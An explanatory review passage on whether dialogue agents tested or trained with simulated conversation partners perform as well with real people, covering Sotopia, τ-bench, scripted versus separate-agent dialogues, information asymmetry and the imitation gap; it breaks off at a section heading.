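# Do Simulated Social Interactions Prepare Dialogue Agents for Real People?

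## Simulated conversations and what it means for them to transfer

A dialogue agent is a program that holds a conversation to get something done, such as answering a question, changing a flight booking or agreeing on a price. Developers need a conversation partner to test one, and they now very often use another language model, prompted to play a customer, a student or a friend. A model that plays the human user of an assistant is called a user simulator. Whether an agent that does well with a simulated partner also does well with people is an empirical question, and studies of it differ a good deal in what they compare.

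One reason to simulate conversations is that people are slow and expensive conversation partners. The survey *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) noted that tests with recruited participants can compare only a very small number of systems, and that an agent can rarely learn by trial and error from such participants outside simple applications. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* that an undertrained model can make its mistakes on a simulator without harming anyone. Finally, chatbot developers lack large, high-quality collections of human dialogue, as Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) observed in *Is this the real life?*, so they have language models write the dialogues instead.

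Developers use simulated conversations both to test agents and to train them. In τ-bench, a well-known customer-service benchmark, an agent with access to software tools serves a simulated customer, and a program then checks whether the database ended up in the right state. For training, an agent can imitate generated dialogues or learn from rewards. Suh and colleagues used rewards. Their simulator receives an intent, such as having a text rewritten concisely, which the assistant never sees. The simulator and the assistant take at most five turns each. Two other language models then read the whole conversation and the intent, and each gives a whole-number score from 0 to 10. The average score is the reward, and the training algorithm makes replies that earned high rewards more likely. A model that rates a finished conversation, whether for a benchmark or as a reward, is called an automatic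 judge. If the simulated user is a prompted chat model, this whole loop can run without human participants.

### A chair for sale in Sotopia

Much of the work on role-played conversation uses Sotopia, a text environment from Carnegie Mellon University that Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *SOTOPIA*. Two parties, each either a model or a person, play characters with private goals. A complete conversation is called an episode.

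A task consists of a scenario, two characters and a goal for each. GPT-4 drafted 90 scenarios, drawing inspiration from older datasets, and 40 characters, each with an age, an occupation, personality traits, values, a piece of public information and a secret. The researchers corrected the drafts by hand and threw out a tenth of the scenarios. For each of the 90 scenarios, they drew five pairs of characters whose relationship suited the situation, giving 450 tasks.

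In one scenario, both parties know that one person is selling an antique chair for $100 on a patio and the other is interested. The buyer's goal is to buy it for $80 and the seller's is to sell it for $90, but neither sees the other's goal. This situation, in which each party knows things the other does not, is called information asymmetry. How much the two know about each other's characters depends on their relationship. Relatives, friends and romantic partners see the other's whole profile except the secret, acquaintances see the name, occupation, pronouns and public information, and strangers see none of the profile.

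The parties take turns to speak, gesture, perform a physical action, do nothing or leave, all in text. The episode ends when somebody leaves or after 20 turns, a limit the researchers chose because people could normally finish most of the tasks within it. A judge then scores each party separately on seven dimensions.

| Dimension | Range | What the judge rates |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the party achieved its private goal |
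| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether the behavior is natural and fits the character |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Whether the party learned something new and important |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | Whether the party kept hidden what it wanted to hide |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the relationship improved or suffered |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Breaches of norms or laws |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | Money, goods or prospects gained or lost |

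Parties are expected to keep secrets and obey rules, so they can only lose points on those measures. Researchers who build on Sotopia tend to rely on the goal completion score in the first row, and the chair example shows how much that score depends on judgment. No price satisfies both goals, and a sale at $85 leaves each party $5 short. The judge is instructed to give credit for progress but must decide how many of the ten points to award.

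### What would have to carry over

External validity here is the extent to which results found in simulation also hold in conversations with real people. Researchers have borrowed the term "sim-to-real gap" from robotics to describe the difference between results with simulated people and results with real ones.

How closely simulated results must match real ones depends on how they will be used. A company about to release a customer-service agent needs an accurate success rate, so an agent that served 75 of 100 simulated customers should serve about 75 of 100 real ones. A researcher choosing the better of two agents only needs the ranking to be right. Claims that training helped also depend on ranking, since they compare an agent after training with the same agent before it. If real people are harder to deal with and every agent's success rate drops by about ten points, the simulated rates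 are too high but the ranking still holds. The ranking may change if some agents lose much more than others.

The ranking of dialogue systems has changed between test callers and the public even when the test callers were real people. *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010*, by Black, Burger and colleagues, compared telephone systems that gave out bus times in Pittsburgh. The systems were first tested in control calls, made mostly by dialogue researchers with assigned trips, and three of them then answered calls from the public. The system that did best in the control test completed 89.4% of those calls correctly, but only 64.6% of the public's. Another went from 74.6% to 71.9% and took the lead, while the third fell from 64.9% to 60.3%. Much of the variation came from speech recognition, which made more errors with live callers, so the size of the drop can't be used to predict results in typed chat.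 The suspected cause of the change in ranking is less specific to speech. The new leader guided its callers more tightly, asking for one item at a time, and the researchers thought this had helped with the public but mattered less to callers from research labs.

A simulator can also produce realistic benchmark results from unrealistic dialogues. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) separates concurrent validity, where a benchmark's results resemble those from real dialogues, from content validity, where the simulated dialogues themselves resemble real ones, and notes that researchers often check only the first. If the simulated customers are too easygoing and the judge is too strict, the two errors could cancel out for one agent but not for another. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) asks that simulators be both useful and similar to real users. It adds that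 simulated users' feedback and decisions to stop must depend on how well the agent has worked. If simulated customers thank every agent equally warmly, their feedback can't be used to rank the agents.

For training, *MIMESIS* (2026) proposes much the same two criteria: fidelity to human interaction and transfer of the trained agent. In tests with nine user models not used in training, agents trained with its purpose-built simulator beat agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. This is a strong result about transfer from one simulator to others, but the nine test users were also language models, so it remains unclear how the agents would perform with people.

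### Five things besides the agent

It is tempting to read a score as a property of the agent. It is better to write it as

*V*(agent; partner, information, tasks, judge, stakes),

the average score an agent gets with a given kind of partner, when each side knows certain things, on a certain set of tasks, according to a certain judge, and with something or nothing riding on the outcome. Everything after the semicolon belongs to the test.

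The partner matters because it produces half of every conversation. In reinforcement learning terms, Suh and colleagues describe the user as the environment's transition function, which determines the situation the assistant faces next, given the conversation so far and the assistant's last reply. A chat model playing the user tends to be predictable. People rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get annoyed, which leads an assistant into situations it may never have encountered in training. In the chair example, a seller who drops to $82 at the first objection makes almost any buyer look skilled.

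The effect shows up even when all the partners are models. In the original Sotopia experiments, Zhou and colleagues paired four models from 2023 with one another and found that strong models did worse with weak partners. When GPT-4 and Llama-2-70b-chat had to find out whether they had a friend in common, both failed because Llama-2 kept leaving GPT-4's questions unanswered. The models' ranking could also change with the partner. GPT-3.5 outscored Llama-2 in general, but not when the partner was MPT-30b-chat, the weakest of the four. These models are long out of date, but how their scores changed with the partner is still of interest.

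Simulations can also differ from real conversations in what each party knows about the other. A buyer who knew that the seller was aiming for $90 would bargain differently from one who had to find out. In *Is this the real life?*, Zhou and colleagues let each agent see the other's goal and secret in Sotopia tasks, and goal completion rose significantly compared with the ordinary version, where this information is private. Real conversation partners do not reveal their instructions, so a simulation that reveals them measures an easier skill.

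The tasks can easily change along with another condition, such as the type of partner. GPT-4 averaged 7.62 for goal completion with model partners across the 450 tasks. With human partners, it scored 4.85 on SOTOPIA-hard, the 20 tasks selected as most challenging for it. This drop of nearly three points cannot be attributed to the human partners alone, because the tasks were also harder.

The averages just quoted are scores that GPT-4 assigned as judge. Zhou and colleagues also had human raters score a sample of the Sotopia episodes. For goal completion, the human raters gave GPT-4 an average of 7.30 and GPT-3.5 an average of 5.19, compared with 7.62 and 6.45 from the automatic judge. GPT-4 still ranks higher, but the gap between the two models nearly doubles, from 1.17 points to 2.11. The two sets of scores are not perfectly comparable because the human-rated figures leave out MPT-30b-chat.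 However, leaving out the weakest partner should have raised the scores, and they were lower.

Stakes are the hardest of the five to isolate. Nobody in Sotopia really owns a chair or has to go without $85. Ai, Raux and colleagues (2007) studied the effect of this kind of difference in *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users*, again with the Pittsburgh bus line. They recruited 39 people at the University of Pittsburgh, gave them three trips to ask about and paid them for taking part, with no bonus for success. The recruits completed 80.7% of their tasks, compared with 67% for members of the public who called the same system. The recruits also talked longer and interrupted less, and the researchers concluded that they were more patient and tried harder. But the recruits called from a landline in a quiet lab, while the public might be calling from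 the street and worrying about a bus, so the 14-point gap combines the effects of stakes, surroundings and the kind of person who called.

Motivation can also have the opposite effect. *Beyond Turing* (2019) points out that crowd workers, who earn money by finishing many small jobs quickly, complete the assigned task but do not insist on a particular outcome, even if the scenario calls for one. A worker playing the buyer might well agree to pay $90 for the chair and move on to the next job.

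Researchers usually vary only one or two of the five at once. Letting a single model write both sides of a dialogue changes the information. Having a person take one side, or replacing simulated customers with human ones, changes the partner. Having people rate finished episodes changes the judge, and splitting results by difficulty changes the tasks. Studies that train an agent in simulation and then test it on people usually change both the partner and the judge, because the participants talk with the agents and then say which one they preferred.

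The cleanest designs change only the agent's conversation partner. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with 451 people and kept the same 165 tasks, agent and reward rule, so a difference in the agent's success rate comes from the partner. They caution that an agent that succeeds with a simulator has shown only that it can handle that simulator, and may not do as well with people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) uses the term "miscalibration" for the failure of simulated results to predict real ones, and warns that it can give a misleading picture of what agents can do.

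### Three settings, two of them with people

Dialogue agents can be tested in three settings, two of which count as "tested with people." In the first, a model talks with another model, as in Sotopia's AI–AI episodes. In the second, a model talks with a person playing a role, as in Sotopia's human–AI episodes, where the participant receives a character and a goal just as a model would. In the third, a model talks with a person who has a goal of their own. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* likewise distinguished simulated users, recruited subjects with artificial tasks, and actual users with their own tasks, and considered measurements on actual users the most reliable.

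Most of the "human" results on today's dialogue agents belong to the second setting. The 451 participants in the τ-bench study played customers by following instructions, so someone told to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle had no need to go there. Suh and colleagues came closer to the third setting. Their 283 participants picked a writing task from a list, such as a blog post about learning a language as an adult, and answered questions about it beforehand, such as who the post was for. They could choose something they knew about, but only from the researchers' list.

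The second and third settings differ in the person's goal, so the same person can belong to both. *Beyond Turing* describes paid testers who found the agent useful and came back to it of their own accord. Their return visits then counted as dialogues with real users.

Role-players may also be easier for dialogue agents to handle than real users. In both Pittsburgh comparisons, the systems did better with callers on assigned trips than with the public. Nobody has shown that the same is true of typed conversations with language models. If it is, a study that finds agents do worse with role-playing participants than with simulators will understate how much worse they do with real customers.

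## One writer who knows everything versus two agents with private information

A developer can generate a practice dialogue in a single request by giving a language model both characters and their goals and asking for the whole conversation. Alternatively, two copies of the model can hold the conversation turn by turn, each given only its own character's information. Dialogues written in a single request tend to read better, and their characters achieve their goals more often. In *Is this the real life?*, Zhou and colleagues examined how much of that success remains when neither model is given its partner's goal.

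### Three versions of the same episode

The researchers ran Sotopia's tasks in three modes. In the omniscient script mode, one model writes the whole dialogue in one pass, in the third person, seeing both characters' goals and secrets. In the separate agents mode, two instances of a model take turns, each speaking for one character and seeing only that character's goals and secrets. The "mind readers" mode works the same way, except that each agent can also see the other character's goals and secrets.

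GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B each produced 450 episodes in every mode, and GPT-4 scored them all. The researchers then repeated the runs with characters who had names but no profiles, in case the rich backgrounds were driving the results. With models this old, the differences between modes matter more than the scores themselves. These are the averages for goal completion, out of 10:

| Model and characters | Separate agents | Mind readers | Omniscient script |
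|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, full profiles | 6.95 | 7.45 | 8.44 |
| GPT-3.5, names only | 6.94 | 7.64 | 8.44 |
| Mixtral, full profiles | 7.49 | 8.30 | 8.40 |
| Mixtral, names only | 7.34 | 8.03 | 8.48 |

The script wins in every row, but a script differs from a pair of agents in several ways at once. One author writes it, in one pass, from outside the scene, knowing everything. The mind readers make it possible to separate out the knowledge, because the script's lead is the sum of two steps:

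script − agents = (mind readers − agents) + (script − mind readers).

The step from agents to mind readers changes only the information. The step from mind readers to script changes everything else.

With full profiles, information accounts for 0.50 of GPT-3.5's 1.49-point gap, or about a third, and for 0.81 of Mixtral's 0.91-point gap, or almost nine-tenths. With names only, the shares are 47% for GPT-3.5 and 61% for Mixtral. Because the share depends on the model, and apparently on how much the characters' profiles contain, readers can't apply a standard correction to other scripted results to account for the writer knowing everything.

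### A mutual friend and a disputed price

The averages also hide a large difference between tasks. Zhou and colleagues looked separately at one cooperative task and one competitive task.

In the cooperative task, called Mutual Friends, two strangers at a party try to find out whether they have a friend in common. Each has a list of friends with their hobbies and employers, and is told not to simply list the names. In one episode, Donovan knows Chris, Chester, Wendell, Demetrius and Jacob, while Benjamin knows Joseph, Lillian, Vivian, Murray and Jacob. A single writer who sees both lists only has to notice that Jacob is on each, but separate agents have to search, for instance by asking whether the other knows anyone who likes shooting sports.

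GPT-3.5 averaged 5.86 on this task as separate agents and 9.78 as a scriptwriter. The mind readers scored about as well as the script and significantly better than the ordinary agents, though they too took turns and spoke in the first person. The ordinary agents therefore scored lower because they couldn't see each other's lists. A script's near-perfect score here is no evidence that the model can find things out by asking, because the scriptwriter could already see both lists.

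Craigslist, the competitive task, is a sale like that of the antique chair. The buyer and seller each get a product description and a target price. GPT-3.5 averaged 2.73 as separate agents and 7.75 as a scriptwriter. This time the mind readers scored significantly below the script, even though they knew the other side's target.

A buyer who learns that the seller wants $90 for the chair knows that $80 is out of reach unless one of them gives way. The buyer still has to decide whether to give way, and may well see no point in carrying on. A single author controls both characters and can make either one yield whenever the scene needs an ending. The researchers observed that the scripted characters always reached a deal, while separate agents tended to leave when a deal looked unlikely.

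The instructions may also have contributed. The researchers told each agent to try its best to achieve its character's goal, and said it could leave if it felt uncomfortable or lost patience. The scriptwriter's instructions also allowed characters to leave, but didn't urge them to achieve their goals or list reasons for leaving. The mind readers got the same instructions as the agents, including a line saying that only they could see their own goal, which was untrue for them. A bargainer who sees the other's target but believes its own is hidden might hold out longer than one who knows both are visible. The experiment can't separate the effect of these instructions from the effect of having one author. An easy test would be to rerun the Craigslist task with separate agents and without the line about losing patience.

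A simulation of a search task like Mutual Friends becomes much more informative when it hides each party's list from the other. Bargaining also requires two parties who can refuse each other, so hiding the target prices from a single author would not be enough, even if it were possible.

### Readers prefer the scripts

The researchers compared naturalness by showing graduate students a script and a separate-agents dialogue side by side and asking which sounded more like an interaction two people would have in that scenario. They collected 30 annotations per comparison. The students clearly preferred the scripts, choosing them about 73% of the time for GPT-3.5.

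Length was probably part of the reason. GPT-3.5's separate agents used nearly 30 words per turn, compared with about 16 in its scripts. In one scenario, Naomi has been driving for five hours and wants to swap, while her friend Lena wants to rest. In the script, Naomi yawns, Lena notices, and within a few short lines they are looking for a place to stop. The separate agents explain their feelings in full paragraphs and repeat themselves.

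This long-windedness seems to be more a trait of particular chat models than a result of agents not knowing each other's goals. GPT-3.5's mind readers averaged 27.8 words per turn, and Zhou and colleagues thought their dialogues read much like those of ordinary agents, although they did not ask annotators to judge this. They also tried to make the agents less wordy by adding examples of casual phrasing and a warning against repetition to the prompt. This worked for GPT-4 in almost all cases but not reliably for other models.

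The automatic ratings did not show the difference that the students noticed. GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5's scripts and separate agents the same average believability score, 9.35 out of 10, although that dimension is supposed to cover natural behavior. But the students could see both characters' goals while reading, which may have made it harder to notice when a scripted character knew too much. They also judged finished dialogues without taking part in them, and a dialogue can be pleasant to read even if its author would make a poor conversation partner.

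### Reporting who knew what

Separate agents are more realistic than a single scriptwriter in what each side knows, but no person took part in any of these conversations. The study shows that a model's scripts overstate what the same model achieves when it talks to a copy of itself with private goals. It doesn't estimate how the model would do with people, who might answer a question about mutual friends more helpfully than GPT-3.5 did, or might haggle harder.

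Other limits affect the size of the gap. GPT-4 assigned all the goal scores, and the researchers acknowledge that automatic judges can favor certain styles of language, so the scripts may have scored higher partly because their prose was smoother. All the scenarios were in English. Sotopia also has few purely cooperative tasks, such as cooking a meal or assembling furniture together, so the conclusions about cooperation depend heavily on Mutual Friends.

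Zhou and colleagues concluded that published studies often don't report whether one model wrote the dialogue or several models took part. Zhou's team had to read the code for Park and colleagues' well-known 2023 simulation of a town of AI characters to find out how its conversations were generated. They found that an early version used something close to script mode and that a later version used a different function.

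Their remedy is a "simulation card," based on the cards that developers publish with new models. It records whether the simulation has one agent or several, whether the agents have different information, what kind of agents they are, and whether people take part. It also has entries for the intended use, metrics, ethical considerations and caveats. Alongside the card, the researchers ask authors to state how much each agent can see and to justify the choice.

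A bare "yes" under information asymmetry would not be enough, as their appendix illustrates. In the sample prompt for a separate agent, Donovan's instructions include Benjamin's background and secret, although the two are strangers, and hide only Benjamin's goal. This may be a slip in the printed example. If the episodes ran that way, the mind readers' advantage comes from seeing the other character's goal, and the friend list that goes with it, rather than his secrets.

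### Has the gap narrowed?

Later tests suggest that models still do much worse when information is private. But none of the tests described here repeats all three modes with a newer model. Most of the models named are from 2024 and 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026.

In the closest thing to a repeat, *Resonant Minds*, Shangguan, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o Sotopia's 90 scenarios with 50 new characters. An automatic judge scored goal completion at 8.87 for scripts and 6.54 for separate agents. That gap of 2.33 points is wider than GPT-3.5's, but the characters and prompts had also changed, so it isn't safe to conclude that using separate agents lowers newer models' scores more. It is also unclear what "script" means here, because the paper describes a dialogue agent that receives both sides' profiles and goals, which could be a single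 author or something closer to a mind reader. A simulation card is meant to record this sort of detail.

Human raters saw a much smaller gap. Twenty-two people scored dialogues from three of the scenarios and gave average goal-achievement scores of 3.82 out of 5 for scripts and 3.76 for separate agents. They still preferred the scripts overall, by 40.5% of votes to 23.5%. Three scenarios are too few to overturn the judge's result on the full set, but the human scores are a reason to doubt that the gap is as large as 2.33 points.

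The remaining votes went to a system that Shangguan and colleagues built to make up for the missing information. Before each reply, it writes down a guess at the partner's beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions. It then drafts several replies, and GPT-4o scores them for empathy, strategy and coherence. Without access to the partner's goal, the system scored 7.92 for goal completion, making up more than half of the script's lead. It also kept secrets better than the script did. In one scripted exchange, a character mentions only "a personal situation," yet the other answers that family comes first. The higher score may come from the guessing, but choosing the best of several drafts could help on its own. When the researchers removed components one at a time, they measured speech and video quality, not goal completion.

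*MT-PingEval* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) turns Mutual Friends into a harder game. Each player receives a table of 9, 16 or 25 people with five features each, and exactly one person appears in both tables. Each player has a fixed total of 128 tokens (words or parts of words), which the researchers divide over 2 to 16 turns. More turns should help whenever a question can build on the last answer, and should never hurt, because the players could always split one long message into several short ones.

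Scores in the name game rose with the number of turns, but mostly because the models had more chances to guess. With 16 turns, only Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning mode on beat a baseline that proposes a random record each turn. In most of the other games, extra turns made no difference or made things worse. When the task was to identify a picture from a partner's description, models often answered long before their turns ran out.

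Eisenstein and colleagues found informally that people also have trouble finding a good strategy for the name game. In an earlier study with a similar picture task, pairs of people succeeded 86 to 91% of the time, better than the models, but they had no limit on turns or words and faced a different number of pictures.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) offers a sharper comparison with people. It uses a design from social psychology in which the shared facts point to a wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only by pooling what each member alone knows. In one task, four agents must choose where to evacuate. All of them know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels ready, that East Town, through a tunnel, offers shelter, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill.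 One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The other two each know half of the report that a burning obstacle has stranded a truck on the way to the tunnel. The right choice is North Hill, which also has a driveway. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

Across 15 models and 65 tasks, groups of agents that had to pool their facts chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. The agents could use a fact once one of them had mentioned it, but they tended to settle on what everyone already knew and didn't ask what else the others might know. People also did worse when they had to pool facts. On three of the tasks, their score fell 22 percentage points, from 60.4% with all the facts to 38.5%. GPT-4.1 fell 50 points on the same tasks,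 from 73.3% to 23.3%.

The overall gap of 50 points is partly due to how Li and colleagues chose their tasks. GPT-4.1 generated 57 of the 65 tasks, and the researchers kept a task only if GPT-4.1 usually solved it with all the facts and usually failed with some of them missing. Everyday conversations aren't selected this way, so although the gap is good evidence of a weakness, we can't reliably estimate from it how often that weakness would matter.

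Studies with different tasks also suggest that private information makes social interaction harder for models. In *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), two agents had to solve a maze together, each with a random half of the cells hidden. Eisenstein and colleagues summarize this as significantly harder than letting one agent see the whole map. *AgentSense* (2025) tested models in 1,225 social scenarios and found that even GPT-4o needed to improve at reasoning about private information. In *PAC-BENCH* (2026), collaboration got sharply worse when agents had to reach a shared objective without revealing sensitive details, a restriction that Sotopia's characters with secrets also face.

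One explanation for these failures is that agents tell each other what they prefer without conveying how strongly, as Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, show with a small mathematical model. Suppose the probability that "yes" is the right answer is

*p* = 0.5 + 0.20 *b*₁ + 0.15 *b*₁*b*₂ + 0.10 *b*₁*b*₂*b*₃,

where each *b* is +1 or −1 with equal chance. Alice sees *b*₁ and *b*₃, and Bob sees *b*₂. Say the values are +1, −1 and +1. Then *p* is 0.45 and the better answer is "no."

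If the two exchange only recommendations, they never reach the correct answer, "no." Alice doesn't know *b*₂, so the terms containing it average out to zero. This gives her a probability of 0.70, and she recommends "yes." Bob infers that *b*₁ is +1, calculates 0.55 and also recommends "yes." But he would have recommended "yes" with the opposite value of *b*₂ too, so Alice learns nothing and repeats her recommendation. If they exchange probabilities instead, Alice can infer from Bob's 0.55 that *b*₂ is −1. She then calculates 0.45 and switches to "no." With these weights, exchanging only recommendations leads to the wrong choice in a quarter of all cases.

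This works only if the stated probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that answers given a 70% chance are right about 70% of the time. When Shi and colleagues had pretrained language models solve mazes together, asking them to state probabilities was often no better than having them propose moves. Correcting the probabilities for each model's biases before passing them on improved the results for every model tested. But learning the corrections requires many past cases in which the right answer is known. Such cases are easy to get for mazes, but it is less clear what the right answer would be when two people haggle over a chair.

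## Training on scripted dialogues

Scripted dialogues are cheap to produce, so developers have trained chatbots on large numbers of them. For *SODA*, Kim, Hessel and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3.5 write about 1.5 million conversations at roughly two cents each. They started from simple facts about everyday life, for example that people who get closer to a goal must have taken a first step. GPT-3.5 expanded each fact into a story of two or three sentences, then wrote the characters' whole conversation in one go. The story for this example was about a woman named Madeleine and her coach.

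Crowd workers compared 300 of these dialogues with samples from two collections written by people and found the machine-written ones more natural, consistent and specific. Kim and colleagues also trained a small model, COSMO, to produce the next reply in such conversations. Judges preferred COSMO's replies to human-written ones from another dataset by 55% to 45%. This is good evidence that a model can learn a natural style from scripts. But SODA consists mainly of social chitchat, and the judges compared single replies without talking to COSMO.

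Developers have also chosen scripts for more sensitive conversations. *Cactus* (2024), a collection of psychological counseling dialogues, uses scripts throughout because crowd workers rated them as significantly more natural than dialogues between two agents. *DiaCBT* (2025) does the same, citing that comparison.

### Fine-tuning on 1,252 scripts

In *Is this the real life?*, Zhou and colleagues tested whether a model trained on scripts keeps the scripts' advantages when it plays only one of the characters. They created 269 new scenarios in the style of Sotopia's, each with five pairs of characters, and used GPT-3.5 to write the scripts. They then dropped episodes that were too incomplete for GPT-4 to score, which left 1,252.

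They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on these scripts, which means that they trained the existing model further. For each turn in a script, the model received the speaker's name, the scenario, the speaker's own goal and the conversation so far, and learned to produce what the speaker did next. The input left out the other character's goal, as in the separate agents mode. These are the average goal completion scores, again with GPT-4 as the judge:

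| Tasks | Separate agents, before training | Separate agents, after training | Omniscient script |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6.95 | 7.93 | 8.44 |
| Mutual Friends | 5.86 | 6.00 | 9.78 |
| Craigslist | 2.73 | 7.60 | 7.75 |

(The labels on the paper's table for the two individual tasks contradict its text, but the numbers fit the text when read in the order printed.)

Training closed about two-thirds of the gap to the scripts overall. It closed nearly all of the gap in bargaining but less than 4% in Mutual Friends.

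The agents also halved the length of their turns, to 15 words, and graduate students no longer found the scripts significantly more natural. But the difference was close to significant (p = 0.07), and with so few annotations, the test could easily have failed to detect a modest preference.

### More deals, but not necessarily better bargaining

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 check how many of the Craigslist episodes ended in a sale. The characters made a deal in 94% of the scripts, but untrained agents did so in only 30% of their episodes. Fine-tuning raised their rate to 93%. The researchers concluded that the model had probably picked up the scripts' agreeable style rather than any skill at negotiating.

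The higher goal scores are not evidence against this. A buyer who wanted the antique chair for $80 but paid $90 still got the chair, and a judge that gives credit for progress will probably score that higher than leaving with nothing. If both agents concede easily, both can score well without bargaining.

Prices would be a better measure of skill. If trained buyers paid $83 on average and untrained buyers paid $87 to the same sellers, the trained buyers would have learned something about bargaining. The sellers would have to stay the same because a fine-tuned buyer may get a low price from a fine-tuned seller just by asking.

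Some of the increase in deals may still be an improvement. The untrained agents reached a deal in only 30% of negotiations, and real buyers and sellers might settle more often. Zhou and colleagues don't report a deal rate for people, so it is unclear whether 30% or the trained agents' 93% is closer to normal. But an agent that accepts almost any offer would be easy for a human seller to exploit.

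Training data can become too agreeable even when the dialogues aren't written by a single scriptwriter. *PsychēChat* (2026) generated counseling dialogues through interactive role-play, then kept only those in which the client reached at least one goal and ended without negative emotions. A model trained on the 1,003 remaining dialogues gets no examples of sessions that end badly.

### Why the trained model guesses

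For Mutual Friends, Zhou and colleagues measured how far into the conversation the shared friend's name was first mentioned. On average, it first appeared 13% of the way through the scripts and 39% of the way through dialogues between untrained separate agents. In a 20-turn conversation, that is roughly the third turn compared with the eighth.

In one script, Donovan and Benjamin each say why they came to the party, and then Donovan asks whether Benjamin knows Jacob, though he has four other friends he could have asked about. The fine-tuned model copied this direct approach but couldn't see both lists. Playing Donovan, it asked about Chris, was told that Benjamin knew nobody like that, and then tried Demetrius. An untrained agent found Jacob in the same scenario, but it did so by reading out its whole list of names, against its instructions.

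The same problem can arise whenever a learner imitates someone who knows more. Let *h* be the history, meaning everything the learner can see when it has to act, and let *z* be a fact that only the scriptwriter can see. The writer chooses action *a* with probability *p*(*a* | *h*, *z*). The learner chooses it with probability *π*(*a* | *h*), which can't depend on *z*. Standard training penalizes the learner for giving a low probability to what the writer did. For a given history, the average penalty is

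−Σ*z* *p*(*z* | *h*) Σ*a* *p*(*a* | *h*, *z*) log *π*(*a* | *h*).

If we group the terms by action, each log *π*(*a* | *h*) is multiplied by the writer's average probability of taking that action. The penalty is lowest when the learner's probabilities equal those averages:

*π*(*a* | *h*) = Σ*z* *p*(*a* | *h*, *z*) *p*(*z* | *h*).

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call this result "policy averaging." The learner does what the writer would have done on average across the possible values of *z*.

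Suppose the mutual friend is equally likely to be any of Donovan's five friends, and the writer always names the right one at once. The writer says "Jacob" with probability 1 if the friend is Jacob and 0 otherwise. The learner therefore says "Jacob" with probability 1 × 1/5 + 0 × 4/5 = 1/5, and likewise for each of the other four names. Its first guess is right one time in five. A larger model or more scripts of this kind wouldn't help, because this is already the best possible imitation.

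Donovan could do better by asking what Benjamin's friends do for fun. Benjamin's friends shoot, skateboard or collect elements, while Donovan's surf or ride mountain bikes, except for Jacob, who shoots. A truthful answer would therefore leave only Jacob. But a writer who can see both lists doesn't need the question, so the learner may never see it in training. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) makes the general point that when an expert already has the information, imitating the expert doesn't show a learner how to look for it.

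Weihs and colleagues use a game with doors to show how much this can hurt performance. One door gives a reward of 1 but needs a code, which a player has to find by trial and error. The other doors are unlocked, and one of them gives 2 while the rest give −2. An expert who knows the best door opens it immediately. With five unlocked doors, an imitator picks one at random and gets (2 − 4 × 2)/5 = −1.2 on average. It could have earned 1 by learning the code, but the expert never uses the code.

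A model can learn the writer's action without seeing the hidden fact if the action doesn't depend on that fact. *RAIL* (2026) gives this as a sufficient condition for a learner to be able to match its teacher exactly. The condition also plausibly explains all three of Zhou and colleagues' results. Casual phrasing doesn't depend on the other character's friends, so the model could copy it. Agreeing to a sale probably depended little on the other side's target price, since scripted characters almost always agreed. Naming the right friend depended entirely on hidden information, and training barely improved it.

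### Mistaking a guess for evidence

A learner may also treat its own guess as confirmed. In our example, the first friend named in a script is always the mutual friend. By Bayes' rule, someone reading the script can conclude from the word "Jacob" that the friend is Jacob with probability

(1 × 1/5) / (1 × 1/5 + 0 × 4/5) = 1.

This is correct for a reader, because the writer knew the answer. But if the learner has just picked "Jacob" at random, the probability is still 1/5. A model that has learned the pattern from the scripts might start talking about their mutual friend before Benjamin has confirmed anything.

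Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this a "self-delusion." The remedy is to treat the learner's own actions as interventions, written do(*a*), which carry no information about what was already true:

*P*(*z* | do(*a*)) = *P*(*z*).

The learner should update its beliefs only when it sees how the other person reacts.

Ortega and colleagues illustrate the difference with a slot machine that has five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. An imitator that doesn't know the best arm starts by giving each arm a 20% chance of being the best. If it happens to pull arm 3 and treats this as the expert's choice, it raises that arm's probability to 60%. If the arm then pays nothing, the probability falls to 33%, which is still higher than at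 the start. The correct figure is about 8%.

In two of three simulated runs of 20 rounds each, the imitator that made this mistake settled on a wrong arm, in one case pulling it 19 times. All three imitators that treated their own choices as interventions ended up pulling mostly the best arm.

Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when observations are informative, and conversation partners usually give clearer feedback than slot machines. A reply like "I don't know any Chris" makes delusion unlikely, and in Zhou and colleagues' example the fine-tuned model did move on to another name. A vague reply like "That name rings a bell" would be riskier. Zhou and colleagues documented the guessing but didn't test whether the model gave its guesses too much weight.

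Adding more scripts wouldn't correct the delusion. After a wrong guess about Chris, the learner needs to know what an expert would do next, but any script that opens with a question about Chris comes from an episode in which Chris is the mutual friend. Ortega and colleagues' solution requires an expert who can respond to the learner's own actions during training. Even then, if the expert never asks about hobbies, the learner will have more accurate beliefs but will still guess names.

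### Repairing the scripts or the training

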